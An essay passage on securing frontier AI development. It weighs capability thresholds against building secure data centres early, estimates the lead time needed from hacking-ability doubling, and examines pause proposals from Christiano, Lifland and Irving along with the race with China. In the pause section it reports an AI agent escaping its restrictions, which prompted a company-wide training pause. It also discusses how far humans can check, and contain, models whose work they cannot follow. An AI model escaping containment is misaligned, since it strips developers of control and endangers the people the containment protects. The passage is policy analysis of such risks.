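The other dispute is whether a developer should trust the work of a model it also has to contain. The faster the model works, the less of its work people can check. Proofs don't help people check judgements such as which supplier to trust or which alarm to ignore. Dean expects superhuman AI to make many security decisions by 2028.

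The dilemma gets worse as models improve. Christiano predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow, BetaKit reports. People can still understand most of what current models do when repairing code or tightening a configuration. That is a reason to use AI labour on defences now, even though next year's models would do the work faster.

### Waiting for a threshold or building ahead

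Developers' safety policies mostly tie stronger security to capability thresholds. A company tests its models and adds protection once one of them can do something dangerous. This avoids spending billions on a threat that may come late or not at all, and lets the company design its defences against an attacker it has seen.

The difficulty is the warning time. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months and a developer needs 24 months to build its defences, models will handle tasks 34 times as long by the time it has finished:

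2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34.

The developer would have to set its threshold at about 3% of the task length that it considers dangerous. Few companies would start a project costing billions when models are still so far from that length. If the buildings and chips are ready and the switch takes six months, the task length that models can handle grows only 2.4-fold in that time, and the developer can wait until models reach about 41% of the dangerous length. Thresholds therefore work for measures that take months, as long as the developer has already paid for those that take years.

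That is roughly what Nevo and the Task Force mean by "optionality". Companies and governments would develop the means to reach SL5 but wouldn't have to use them until a model required it. Nevo says this doesn't in itself slow AI progress, which removes the main reason companies give for delaying. But money and engineers that go into secure buildings aren't available for research. Ladish guesses that security would take a third of the budget, which any company would find hard to accept while its competitors spent nothing.

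Building early also risks building the wrong thing, because the draft standard still leaves basic design questions open and a site designed in 2026 might not suit the chips of 2029. A small pilot site would answer some of these questions cheaply. Waiting for all the answers would use up the time that building early is meant to save.

### Whether a pause buys time

If the defence can't go faster, developers could slow the attacker's development. OpenAI has twice announced pauses in work on its strongest models. In August 2026, it put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, the company reported in *Path to Astra*. After an agent escaped its restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust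 of India reported.

It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. Zvi's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as new OpenAI models in November, but OpenAI may have trained them mostly before the pause. HuffPost Greece's *OpenAI και Anthropic* relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are developing unreleased models much stronger than their public ones, while some of their employees propose suspending training. The report suggests that development has continued in some form.

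OpenAI meant these pauses to fix specific failures of containment. Two weeks is long enough to repair a test environment, but it is about 2% of a two-year construction project. A developer also has to defend against both its own next model and outsiders' models, and a pause by one company stops only its own model from improving.

Calls for a longer slowdown grew during the year. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, covered an open letter in the summer that asked for the pace of AI development to be controlled. In November Christiano gave three public lectures and argued, in the words of Christiano and Wiblin, that "we should probably slow down now". His argument about security goes roughly as follows:

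1. At some point developers will probably build a model so dangerous that they need to stop and make it safe.
2. If their security is weak at that point, a rival can steal the model or the methods behind it.
3. The rival will then press on, and the developers can no longer afford to stop.
4. So developers should first secure their weights and research secrets, and pause algorithmic progress until they have.

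The argument's main strength is its premise that every later pause depends on security. A company that waits to improve security until its model is dangerous will be pausing while its most valuable secret is poorly protected. Zvi adds that protecting a model from a state seems impossible if it is deployed across several large cloud services, but might be possible if the model is kept inside the company.

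Christiano's forecasts are less certain than the logic. He says that no quantitative model supports any particular probability of an AI takeover and that such numbers are subjective. His condition for ending the pause is also demanding. A pause until companies had secured both weights and research secrets could last years, since Dean expects the secrets to reach the top level of security only in 2028, even with superhuman AI helping. A pause until they had secured only the weights would be shorter, but a rival could still steal the secrets.

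### Whether rivals would catch up

The usual objection is that others won't wait. In *China’s AI runs on American chips*, Rodriguez quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, as saying that the US is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) quotes this passage and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

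The objection is decisive on the simplest assumption, which is that American developers stop completely and Chinese developers keep their present speed. A lead of six and a half months would then be gone in that time, well before anyone could finish a secure data centre. If the Americans worked at half speed instead, the lead would last 13 months.

But Chinese developers probably wouldn't keep their present speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that their lag would double to 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow the Americans. They distill American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and may benefit from stolen secrets, so they would have less to copy if those companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that the US would lose a large part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it restricted computing power or automated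 research. Waiting longer to release new models would probably keep the gap the same and might widen it.

This supports slowing down more than stopping, because ChinaTalk's scenarios involve restrictions and delays, not a complete halt. The estimate concerns China's position relative to the US and doesn't show that a slowdown could last the two or three years SL5 may need. If a Chinese developer took the lead, its progress would no longer depend on following others.

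Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, agrees that the lead is too short, but he wants the US to respond by pausing AI research as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the US is serious, and the US would then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, longer than any American lead could last. Building secure sites takes less time, so an agreement too short for his other aims could still be long enough for security.

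A single company could also pause conditionally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading developer stop its capability research, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if other developers don't pause too. The company would risk a few months of its lead instead of all of it. Irving concedes that the evidence of whether others were following would be ambiguous, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

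Better security would also make any of these pauses less damaging to a developer's competitive position. If theft is one of the ways rivals keep up, a developer that prevents it starts its pause with a longer effective lead. The quickest measures, such as complete monitoring and giving fewer people access, take weeks or months, so a developer could have them in place before a pause and use the pause itself to work on the buildings and chips.
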